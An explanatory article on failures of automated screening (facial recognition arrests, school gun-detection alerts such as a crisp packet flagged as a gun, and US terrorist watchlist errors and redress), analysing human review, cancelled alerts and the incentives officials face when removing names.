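US immigration agents use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match was "definitive" and that an agent could ignore contrary evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful and said that it uses a high matching threshold.

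A high threshold should make false matches rare, but the results of Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agents will find the remaining ones harder to recognise by eye, which makes documents more important. A birth certificate alone doesn't prove that its holder is the person named on it, so an agent may reasonably look up the record rather than disregard the certificate.

### Are the searches only leads?

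Police departments and vendors usually say that a search provides a lead, never an identification. On this view, a false match is like a mistaken tip from the public. It takes up some of a detective's time, and the person is then cleared by ordinary investigation. West Fargo's decision shows that this can work. The known wrongful arrests are also few compared with the number of searches. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches, according to a US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka.

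The 16 cases are only those that are publicly known. Defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about, and Nate Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union says that police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of facial recognition, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

The complaints also describe departments that already allowed facial recognition searches only as leads. Alain Vizcay Osorio's complaint says this was the policy in Florence, Kentucky, where a detective arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024 after a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his case proceed, ruling that police can't arrest somebody on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

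A rule that police may treat a facial recognition match only as a lead does little unless it defines what counts as corroboration. Detroit police could have claimed to follow such a rule in the Williams case, because they had a lineup as well as a match. Three years after Williams's arrest, they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a facial recognition search and a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim's description of the culprit hadn't mentioned pregnancy. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

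Detroit changed its rules in 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, and they need independent evidence before putting that person in a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers and to review its facial recognition cases back to 2017. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 also bans lineups based only on a match.

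Detroit's rule would have prevented the Williams and Woodruff arrests if officers had obeyed it. Indiana's rule wouldn't have helped Lipps, whose complaint mentions no lineup. The match was the only evidence against her, so a rule requiring detectives to tell the judge in any warrant application when that is the case would have helped her more.

Detectives should also have to look for evidence against the match. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* describes the arrest of Robert Dillon in August 2024, after software listed him as a possible match for a man who approached a child in a Florida restaurant. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer there, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. According to his complaint, the investigating officer never considered this and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application.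 The officer had eight months between the match and the arrest to ask the restaurant's staff whether they knew Dillon.

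## Gun detection in schools: an unseen weapon and a cancelled alert

People who check a software report of a gun in a school have a minute or two at most, because a real gunman could start shooting in that time, whereas the detectives in the wrongful arrest cases often had months to look for evidence that a match was wrong. Gun detection software made by the Virginia company Omnilert was involved in two opposite failures in 2025. In January it gave no alert before a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. In October it mistook a crisp packet for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. School officials cancelled that alert within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed a 16-year-old.

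### From a video frame to a police call

Omnilert's software searches still frames from a school's existing security cameras for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner. Using a technique called object detection, it draws a box around anything that resembles a gun and scores how likely the object is to be one, as NewsChannel 5's *No metal detectors were in place during the shooting* explains. The company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, says in Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second. It then sends a picture, a short video and the camera's location to a person who checks whether the threat is real.

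That person can work for the vendor or for the customer, according to Omnilert. At Kenwood, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first and then forwarded it to the school district's safety staff. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the safety staff either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should do anything more.

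The confidence score is easy to misread. It measures only how much a shape looks like a gun, and guns are much rarer in schools than phones, umbrellas and crisp packets, so even a high-scoring alert may well be false. The Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to a lawsuit that four students later filed. The same lawsuit cites a finding by Maryland's Inspector General for Education that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false and needed no police response (WSVN, *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*).

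### Why nobody saw the gun at Antioch

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student killed a 16-year-old girl in the Antioch cafeteria, wounded other students and then shot himself. The district had installed Omnilert in all its schools about a year earlier, under a two-year contract worth about $1 million.

The next day a district spokesman, Sean Braisted, told reporters that the system had failed to detect the pistol, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). He said the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to a survivor's lawsuit quoted in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Fraser instead said that the weapon had not been visible.

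In a statement published with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The company also believes the gunman kept the pistol hidden until he started shooting.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the gunman was in the picture but too far away, a sharper camera might have helped. If the camera pointed elsewhere, the school needed another camera, or the software on more of its existing ones. If the pistol stayed hidden until the shooting began, no camera could have given much warning. The district has since added the software to more cameras, which suggests it considers coverage at least part of the problem.

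None of these statements mentions a person watching the cafeteria camera. Omnilert says that most schools look at their footage only after an emergency, and that a person watching this camera could not have seen the gun either. The school's two police officers were in another part of the building and reached the cafeteria moments after the gunman shot himself.

Human review could not correct the miss because the reviewers, like the railway station operator, see only alerts, and the system raised none. Better training, or three reviewers instead of one, would not have helped.

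Even a prompt alert might have come too late. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that most attackers take out a concealed weapon just before they use it. Fraser says the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a gun. If a gunman fires three seconds after drawing a pistol, the response could start 17 seconds after the first shot. If he walks across a 60-metre car park at 1.4 metres per second, openly carrying a rifle, he is visible for about 43 seconds, which leaves at least 23 seconds to lock the doors. This supports Braisted's point that the system would have been more useful in the 2023 attack on Nashville's Covenant School, where the attacker came from outside with the weapon in view.

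After the shooting, the software sent alerts for the guns that police officers had drawn, including one from the cafeteria camera. Omnilert says this proves that the system was "fully functional". These alerts show that the camera and the alert system worked, but not how often the software would detect a pistol in a student's hand across a crowded room. A district could test its coverage by having a staff member carry a replica gun through every room when the students are away, much as police send known people past their facial recognition cameras. An empty room is an easier test than a full one, but it would at least reveal blind spots like the one in the cafeteria.

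### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, waiting for a lift home after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Most of the times below come from the district's statement, and the dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
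| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert to the district for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | The police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

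The officers pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon. According to the lawsuit, they also handcuffed and searched his three friends. Allen said afterwards that he had wondered whether he was about to die.

The first people to review the alert made the same mistake as the software. Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, told The Baltimore Banner that the company's team had verified the image because it closely resembled somebody holding a gun. He blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

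The district's staff recognised the mistake almost at once, possibly because they had more to look at than the company's reviewers. Mitchell mentions only an image when describing the company's review, but says the district also received a short video. A few seconds of video can show that a boy is eating when a single frame may show only his hand around an object.

### How the cancelled alert reached the police

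Only the central safety office was supposed to act on the alert, but many more people received it. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says the system texted it to a group of administrators and police. The district says such notices go to other staff only "for awareness purposes". Kenwood's principal was one of the recipients.

An automatic cancellation notice went to the same people. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, the Inspector General concluded that the principal had seen the alert but not noticed the cancellation. The principal had received no training on Omnilert.

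The lawsuit says she then took a screenshot of the original alert and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot does not update, so anyone who had only that copy could not see that the alert had been cancelled. The alert remained cancelled in Omnilert's system while at least six police cars drove to the school.

The warning also became more certain as people passed it on. The principal's message said the object might not be a weapon, according to the Inspector General's report, but officers arrived looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. A call from a police officer probably sounded more credible than an automatic text message, although nobody had added any evidence to the original picture. The lawsuit says the responding officers had that picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns (WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County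 schools, police after AI system mistook chips*).

One of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant, so someone in the police department knew the alert was false about 15 minutes before the department sent officers.

The district changed its account of the principal's role. Its spokeswoman first said that the principal had not known about the cancellation and had followed protocol by telling the school resource officer. Later that week she said administrators were expected to work directly with the central security staff. The statement of 28 October referred to ensuring that staff "fully understand and follow established protocols". The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says that the principal overrode the cancellation. That would mean she knew about the cancellation, which the Inspector General's findings contradict. On either account, the police sent officers without checking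 whether the alert was still active.

### Retraining and another search at Parkville

After reviewing the incident, the district promised to include reminders about Omnilert in its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns straight to senior officials. The police agreed to remind school resource officers of the procedures for calls outside school hours. Under these changes, people with no role in the decision would still receive the alerts. The Inspector General recommended sending alerts to fewer people, training staff twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that staff would be less likely to miss a cancellation.

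Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, already sends the alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. He said the district had had no false positives, but that probably depends on what he counts as one, since he also described contacting parents after the system flagged children with toy weapons. His district is also much smaller than Baltimore County, so the shorter list of recipients may not explain its record. Limiting the recipients does, however, prevent a principal from forwarding an alert that someone has already cancelled.

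On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025) gives the date, and WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon. Under the district's procedure, police should be notified only after a reviewer validates an alert, so either a reviewer validated this one or somebody again bypassed the procedure. Reminding principals whom to call would help only if the procedure was bypassed.

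That month the district asked families and staff whether it should keep paying for the system, under a three-year, $2.6 million contract that ends in 2027. It said it had recently retrained administrators and school resource officers (East County Times' *BCPS Wants Public Feedback on Omnilert System* (2025)). Four students sued the district, Omnilert and the police in November 2026. They allege in their complaint that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (2026)). No court has yet ruled on their claims. The district had a procedure for reviewing and cancelling alerts, and its staff used it correctly, but it had no reliable way to ensure that people followed a cancellation once the alert had left the safety office.

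### A clarinet that a reviewer took for a rifle

On 9 December 2025, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes also has trained employees review alerts before sending them on, but their review didn't stop this false alert, and the school went into lockdown.

The police were looking for a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). An officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers then looked more closely at the image and told the officer the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the student in the band room, where the class was hiding. The boy was wearing a military costume for a Christmas-themed dress-up day and had been carrying a clarinet.

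WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) adds that the costume included a tactical vest, which the school didn't mention in its letter to parents. In the letter, the school asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the boy had told police he didn't realize how he was holding the clarinet.

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to send the police than not to. He added that school officials and police chiefs want an alert if a reviewer has even "a fraction of a doubt". Marlow criticised the same tendency, saying that a reviewer who receives a computer alert for a gun, and knows that seconds may be critical, will lean towards calling it a weapon.

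Alaimo's policy can be reasonable, for the same reason that a screener should act on weak evidence of a bomb. If missing a gun is 1,000 times as bad as sending police needlessly, a reviewer should send them even when a picture is 99% likely to be harmless. The right ratio is debatable, because a needless response can also be dangerous, for example if officers who expect a gunman shoot a child holding a clarinet.

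But a confirmation on these terms means only that the reviewer couldn't rule out a gun. Police who hear that a trained person has verified the alert may think there probably is one. If they know how little certainty the reviewer requires, they can send officers just as quickly while warning them that the object may be harmless.

The correction in Florida worked better than the one at Kenwood because it came from the dispatchers who were directing the officer. During the search, they sent him to the band room to look for an instrument. Dispatchers in Baltimore County apparently had no such correction to pass on.

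### Making a cancellation reach everyone

A message saying that all is well is much easier to miss than an earlier one with a picture of an apparent gunman. A better system would change the original alert so that anyone who opens it sees the word "cancelled" across the picture. The cancellation should also arrive with the same sound as the alert. According to the lawsuit, the principal never acknowledged the cancellation notice. If the system had required an acknowledgement, the safety office could have seen that hers was missing and telephoned her.

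Screenshots need a separate precaution because the system can't update them after an alert is cancelled. Every picture the system sends could include the time and an instruction to check the alert's current status. The school resource officer and the dispatcher would then have seen both the time and the instruction.

*Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing the students, recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. It also recommends that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. These measures would have helped at Kenwood even if the principal had still missed the cancellation.

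Having fewer recipients also reduces the risk. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation. The chance that at least one person overlooks it is 18% with ten recipients and 6% with three. Engel says the county has 12 false alerts a day. At that rate, about two cancellations a day would be overlooked by at least one of ten recipients. Nearly all of the people who overlooked one would do nothing, but a single cancelled alert that the principal acted on was enough to cause the incident at Kenwood.

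Schools could go further and tell principals about an alert only after safety staff have validated it. But the review at Kenwood took up to two minutes, which teachers could use to lock their doors during a real attack. A district that instead warns everybody immediately depends more heavily on its cancellations.

Someone also needs the authority to call off the police, and the dispatcher has to know who that is. At Kenwood, three people cancelled the alert, but their decision didn't bind the precinct. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that nobody should be able to override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. Under that rule, a reviewer who mistakenly cancelled a true alert would also stop the police from coming, so it should apply only to reports based on the same alert. A teacher who sees a gun has new evidence and should call the police directly, while a principal who has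 only the picture that the reviewers rejected should call the reviewers.

### Did the systems work as designed?

The vendors and the districts have mostly said that their systems worked. Omnilert said its software "did not malfunction in any way" at Antioch. After the Kenwood incident, it said that "the process functioned as intended", according to ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), and the district's spokespeople agreed. In Florida, the superintendent said the safety system had worked as intended.

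This defence is partly true. No software can recognise a gun outside the camera's view. A detector with a low threshold will flag many harmless objects, and the district's reviewers are there to dismiss them, as they did at Kenwood. By November 2026, Omnilert had acknowledged that what happened to the students "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

However, the claim covers only part of the system. Omnilert says the Nashville district decided which cameras would run its software. In Baltimore County, according to the lawsuit, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police once Omnilert approved an alert. If each organisation answers only for its own component, every component can work as designed while a gunman goes undetected or police handcuff a boy with a crisp packet. In its 2026 statement on Kenwood, Omnilert credits the district's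 staff with cancelling the alert but doesn't mention that its own reviewers had already approved it.

In May 2026, a survivor of the Antioch shooting sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) explains that Omnilert could be liable for failing to tell schools about known limits, such as the effects of distance and camera placement, even if its software worked as designed. According to the lawsuit, Omnilert had advertised "unparalleled reliability" and removed the phrase from its website after the shooting.

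The defence is also hard to test, because it can explain a missed gun as one that was not visible and an alert about a harmless object as proper caution. When a school board member in Baltimore County asked in 2024 for evidence of what the cameras had found, the superintendent replied that the system mainly served as a deterrent and that she knew of no way to count the people it had deterred, according to WYPR (2024). She did offer a report on false alarms. ZeroEyes says its product has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but a school can't tell from that figure how far to trust the software or the people who check it without also knowing how many guns the software missed and how many false alerts the reviewers confirmed.

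## Watchlists: why a name is easier to add than to remove

An entry on a government watchlist rests on an official's judgement, often about secret information, that a person may be involved in terrorism. It can affect that person for years, and it contains no picture that someone who doubts it could check, as they could if a school's gun alert had been triggered by a crisp packet.

Errors on the US terrorist watchlist have included both wrongful listings and omissions. In 2004 an FBI agent put a harmless Stanford student on the no-fly list, and she spent eight years in court before a judge ordered the government to correct its records. In 2009 a man boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb. His father had warned the US embassy about him, but no agency had put him on the watchlist.

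### How a name gets onto the list and off it

The judgment in the student's case, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014), describes the process from nomination to redress.

An FBI agent or another government employee nominates a person for the watchlist. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts which, together with rational inferences from them, suggest that the person is or has been involved in terrorism. The agencies, rather than Congress, set this standard as internal policy, and they can make secret exceptions to it. Between 2004 and 2007 each agency had its own rules. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) keeps the classified evidence in a database called TIDE. The Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs with staff from several agencies, keeps the main watchlist.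 The person receives no notice.

The Screening Center then sends entries from the main list to lists used for specific purposes. Airlines must refuse to carry anyone on the no-fly list, while people on the selectee list go through extra screening. Both lists have additional criteria. The State Department checks another list before it issues visas, and border officers have their own. Canada and Australia also receive some entries.

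When a traveller's name resembles a watchlist entry, the official dealing with the traveller forwards the name to the Screening Center, whose staff decide how to respond. These staff are the system's operators. Like the police officers who check facial recognition alerts, they see only the cases the search has picked out.

A traveller who suspects a mistake can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, DHS TRIP. If the traveller's details match an entry exactly or nearly, the Screening Center's redress staff check whether the traveller is the person listed, whether that person still belongs on the main list, and whether they meet the criteria for the no-fly or selectee list. The staff may ask the nominating agency for new information, but they do no fieldwork, so if the original evidence was wrong, they are likely to review the same wrong evidence again.

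Someone who merely shares a name with a suspect can usually settle the matter with a date of birth or a passport number. It is much harder for someone whose own entry is unjustified, because one suspicious fact can support a nomination but no single document proves that a person is harmless. Such people often don't know what the suspicion was. (Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents on the no-fly list have been able to learn that they are on it, and sometimes a summary of the reasons.)

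The government does not publish how many people are on the list. Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* cites a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which oversees the government's counterterrorism work. That report puts the number at more than one million people, about 6,000 of them Americans. CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* gives a figure of two million and reports that the list nearly doubled in six years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* dates the higher figure to the end of 2023. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a person, since one suspect can use several identities.

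### The form that an FBI agent misread

In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a watchlist nomination form for Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect who was working on a doctorate at Stanford. The form asked agents to tick the lists on which the person should *not* appear. Kelley ticked the four lists he wanted her on, including the selectee list and the State Department's visa list, and left the no-fly list blank. He had unintentionally put her on the no-fly list and kept her off the four he had chosen. He learned of the mistake when he testified in September 2013.

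On most forms a tick means yes, so a form where a tick means no makes this error more likely. A final line such as "this person will not be able to board an aircraft" would probably have alerted Kelley before he sent the form.

On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim, who was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair, arrived at San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter. Airline staff called the police, who handcuffed Ibrahim and held her for about two hours. At around the same time, the Screening Center decided she should not be on the no-fly list and removed her. She flew the next day.

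Ibrahim also lost her visa. The day after her arrest, a State Department official wrote that he had a stack of pending visa revocations, including hers, with "virtually no derogatory information". He would have had to call each FBI agent to find out why these people were under investigation, and he had no time. The department decided that an open investigation was enough reason to revoke a visa, and it revoked hers on 31 January. A colleague explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa. She learned of the revocation in March, when she tried to fly back to the United States and could not board.

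Ibrahim asked for a correction that month. A year later officials wrote to her that they had changed her records if a change was warranted, but did not tell her whether they had changed anything. In September 2006 they took her off the main list because she did not meet the reasonable suspicion standard. They put her back in March 2007, removed her again in May, and re-entered her in October 2009 under a secret exception. That December a consular officer refused her a visa and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

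Ibrahim had sued in January 2006. The government tried several times to have the case dismissed, and in April 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder claimed that the information she wanted was a state secret, according to The Intercept (2014). An appeals court later wrote that her requests for evidence met "stubborn opposition at every turn", in an opinion reprinted by the Department of Justice. LexisNexis' *DOJ Cries 'Terror' in Visa Lawsuit to Cover Up FBI Blunder* (2014) reports that the case took seven years of litigation, two appeals and $3.8 million worth of lawyers' time. At the trial in December 2013, the government's lawyers conceded that she was not a threat to national security.

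Kelley's mistake explains Ibrahim's arrest but may not explain everything that followed. He wanted her on several other lists anyway, and the visa officials relied on the investigation, not on the no-fly entry. Judge William Alsup found that later classified information had led to the visa refusals. The refusals may have been lawful, since some legal grounds for refusing a visa don't require the applicant to be dangerous, but Ibrahim could not challenge the information behind them.

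### Copies that outlast the correction

Alsup wrote that derogatory information can spread through the government's databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away". The Screening Center copies entries to other agencies, and a correction on the main list did not automatically delete the copies. The border database can also pass entries to the visa database, so an error may reach an agency by more than one route. Like the screenshot of the cancelled alert at Kenwood, these copies can outlast a correction, but nobody can see how old they are.

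The judgment names eight lists that receive entries from the main one. If a correction has an independent 95% chance of reaching each list, it has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of reaching all eight. About one correction in three would therefore leave the error on at least one list.

Alsup therefore ordered the government to search every watchlist, remove or correct all references to Kelley's mistake, and certify under oath what it had done for each list. This remedy is thorough, but few people have the means to obtain such an order. A simpler arrangement would be for the other lists to link to the main entry instead of copying it. Every list would then immediately reflect any correction to the main entry, but also any mistake in it.

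### A misspelt name and a missed bomber

Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 on 25 December 2009 as it descended towards Detroit. According to the White House (2010), the device ignited without exploding, injuring him and two other passengers, and the crew restrained him.

His father had gone to the US embassy in Abuja the previous month. The embassy searched for a US visa under a misspelt version of the son's name and missed the valid one he held. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) concluded that the consular officer should have used "fuzzy logic" or a passport number, either of which would probably have found it.

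An exact search treats a name with one wrong letter as a different name. A fuzzy search also returns names that would match if a few letters were changed. Allowing more changes produces more false matches, just as lowering a facial recognition threshold does. False matches with the watchlist were already common. A 2006 audit cited by Alsup found that half of the tens of thousands of possible matches sent to the Screening Center between December 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications.

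In a single worrying case, an officer can rule out false matches quickly. If a fuzzy search returns 20 similar names and each takes a minute to compare with a date of birth, the officer needs 20 minutes. Searching by passport number is better still, because it avoids both the misspelled name and the matches to strangers. But the officer who got an empty result from an exact search had no sign that anything was wrong.

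Even if officials had found the visa, somebody would still have had to revoke it. The State Department could have done so itself but relied on the intelligence agencies to decide whether Abdulmutallab belonged on a watchlist. Embassy officials recommended putting him on the no-fly list. CIA headquarters and NCTC's watchlisting office decided that the evidence justified only an entry in TIDE, which did not place him on any of the watchlists. The committee thought staff at both offices had read the standard too rigidly. Those staff did not believe they could give extra weight to the report of the father's warning.

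Other agencies had information that might have changed this decision. NCTC's watchlisting office normally processed what it received and did not look for more. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because her computer profile had the wrong settings. The National Security Agency had a backlog of reports to review for watchlisting and did not nominate people whom a report only partly identified.

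Two members of the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, reported that several analysts said they had struggled to fit searches of a large volume of intelligence around their daily work. Analysts often had to search several databases separately, and NCTC depended on their memories to connect one report with another. Operators with more cameras than screens have a similar problem, but analysts must also remember what they read on earlier days.

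NCTC told the committee that no single agency was responsible for connecting the reports or accountable for failing to do so. Chambliss and Burr accepted that overlapping work can catch oversights, but wanted one agency to have final responsibility. A simple calculation supports them. If two agencies each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a threat, at least one notices it 75% of the time. If each relaxes because the other is also looking, and each agency's chance falls to 25%, at least one notices it 44% of the time, which is worse than the 50% for one agency working properly alone.

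The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that it was writing with hindsight. The reports about Abdulmutallab were among thousands, and officials had considered other threats more pressing. The fourteen points of failure the committee identified were not necessarily obvious chances to stop him at the time.

### When should an official remove a name?

After the attack, Feinstein and Bond, who led the committee, said in a joint statement that "the no-fly list is too limited". An official who is deciding whether to remove a name can easily imagine the inquiry that would follow a mistake. The argument that such officials keep too many people on the list goes as follows:

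1. If a cleared person carries out an attack, an inquiry may trace the clearance to the official who approved it.
2. If an innocent person stays on the list, most of the cost falls on that person, who may never be able to show that the entry was wrong.
3. Officials give more weight to costs that they would bear themselves.
4. They therefore keep some people on the list whom they would remove if they counted both costs in full.

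Let M be the harm from clearing a real threat, F the harm from keeping an innocent person flagged, and p the probability that the person is a threat. The expected harm is p × M from clearing the person and (1 − p) × F from keeping the flag. Clearing is better when p × M < (1 − p) × F, or p < F/(F + M). If M is 1,000 times F, the cut-off is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so even an official who counts both harms in full should keep the flag on somebody who is 99.8% likely to be innocent.

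The cut-off falls further if the official feels only part of F:

| Share of M the official feels | Share of F the official feels | Official clears only if the chance of a threat is below |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| All | None | 0 (the official never clears anyone who might be a threat) |
| 10% | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |

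The official in the last row is mostly indifferent to both F and M, yet uses the same cut-off as one who feels both in full. The distortion therefore comes from feeling a smaller share of F than of M. An agency could reduce it by also holding officials accountable for wrongful flags, or by taking responsibility itself when a careful clearance turns out badly.

The cut-off also depends on the consequences of the flag. Suppose a flying ban harms an innocent person 100 times as much as an extra search. If M is 1,000 times the harm of the ban, it is 100,000 times the harm of the search. The cut-off is then about 0.1% for the ban and 0.001% for the search, so somebody with a 0.01% chance of being a threat should come off the no-fly list but stay on the selectee list.

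The formula also assumes that the flag would have stopped the attack. But airport screeners might find the bomb anyway, or the attacker might choose another target. If the flag would stop the attack only one time in ten, the expected harm from clearing someone falls to a tenth, and the cut-off for the ban rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

### Do officials really refuse to clear people?

A strict version of the argument, in which officials never clear anyone, is false. In Ibrahim's case they took her off the no-fly list almost at once. Alsup also quotes a Justice Department audit from September 2007, which found that the Screening Center had reviewed the no-fly list between July 2006 and January 2007 and decided to cut it from 71,872 records to 34,230, a reduction of 52%. (Some of these people may have stayed on other lists.)

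The same audit covered 388 redress inquiries closed between January 2005 and February 2007. In about 50 of them (13%), the person had been mistaken for somebody on the list. In about 78 (20%), the Screening Center had to remove the person's own entry. The Center also judged that 45% of the watchlist records connected with the complaints were inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly included.

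People who complain are more likely than others to have a wrong entry, so these rates don't apply to the whole list. The auditors also examined 105 records, and in 38% of them found errors or inconsistencies that the Screening Center's own quality checks had missed. Some of these errors may have been trivial, and the 38% figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points even if the auditors chose the records at random.

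Redress led to an average of three removals a month, while the main list was growing by more than 20,000 records a month. The full review of the no-fly list removed far more names than individual complaints did. This fits the blame argument quite well, because in a review of the whole list no single removal stands out and no official has to take the initiative alone.

But lack of time would produce the same pattern. The State Department official with the stack of revocations wrote about telephone calls and slow replies, not blame. If reviewing an entry takes hours, most entries will stay until a complaint or an audit forces someone to review them. An agency could test the two explanations by giving all reviewers the same files and the same amount of time, but naming only half of the reviewers on their decisions. If fear of blame discourages removals, the anonymous reviewers should clear more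 people.

The Abdulmutallab case fits the argument less well. If officials had feared only missing a threat, the CIA and NCTC should have accepted the embassy's recommendation and put him on the no-fly list. Instead, they applied the evidence standard. One possible reason is that officials routinely leave people off the list, whereas removing a name singles out one person as safe. Divided responsibility may also have weakened the fear of blame.

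A missed threat may not expose an individual official more than a wrongful flag does. The committee's public summary criticises offices and agencies but names no analyst who failed to list Abdulmutallab, while Alsup's judgment names Kelley. However, Kelley's mistake became public only after nine years and a lawsuit that the government fought throughout. An official could reasonably expect that most wrongful flags would never become public.

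### The security case for keeping doubtful names

It can be right to keep a probably innocent person on a list. A bomb on an airliner could kill hundreds of people, and some would say that M is 100,000 times the harm of a flying ban, which lowers the cut-off to about 0.001%. Secrecy also has a purpose. Alsup accepted that telling everyone on the list about their nomination would help terrorists, and a plotter could use a redress application to find out whether the government suspected him.

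The weakness of this case is that nobody can measure a probability of 0.001%. An official reading a thin file cannot tell whether the person's chance of being a threat is one in a thousand or one in a million, so a very low cut-off can justify keeping almost any name. The reasonable suspicion standard avoids this problem by requiring specific facts. It probably also requires a much higher probability than the formula, so an official who follows it will sometimes remove people whom the formula would keep.

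Doubtful names also harm security, because each one can produce false matches that somebody has to check. The analysts who failed to connect the reports on Abdulmutallab already had more to read than they could manage. The government should count the time spent checking false matches as part of F, even if it gives no weight to the person flagged.

### Lawsuits and oversight since *FBI v. Fikre*

Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued in 2013 over his place on the no-fly list. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Department of Homeland Security reviewed his case in 2015 and kept him on the list because he "may pose a threat to civil aviation or national security". In May 2016 the government told him it had removed him and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2024). His lawyers at Jenner & Block say the government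 gave no explanation for removing him.

In March 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Fikre's lawsuit could continue even though the government had promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The decision did not settle what the government must tell Fikre. Papers, Please!'s *Unanimous Supreme Court rules that no-fly case can go forward* reports that two justices did not understand the ruling to require the government to disclose classified information routinely. According to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*, a federal appeals court relied on the ruling in August 2025 to revive a former airman's challenge to his own past listing.

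In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues told the Supreme Court on the government's behalf that people are sometimes removed from the list during their lawsuits. Gadeir Abbas, who argued Fikre's case, sees this as a way to protect the list from scrutiny. The removals could also happen because a lawsuit makes somebody reread the file properly. In either case, a person with a lawyer has a better chance of a real review than one who sends in a form.

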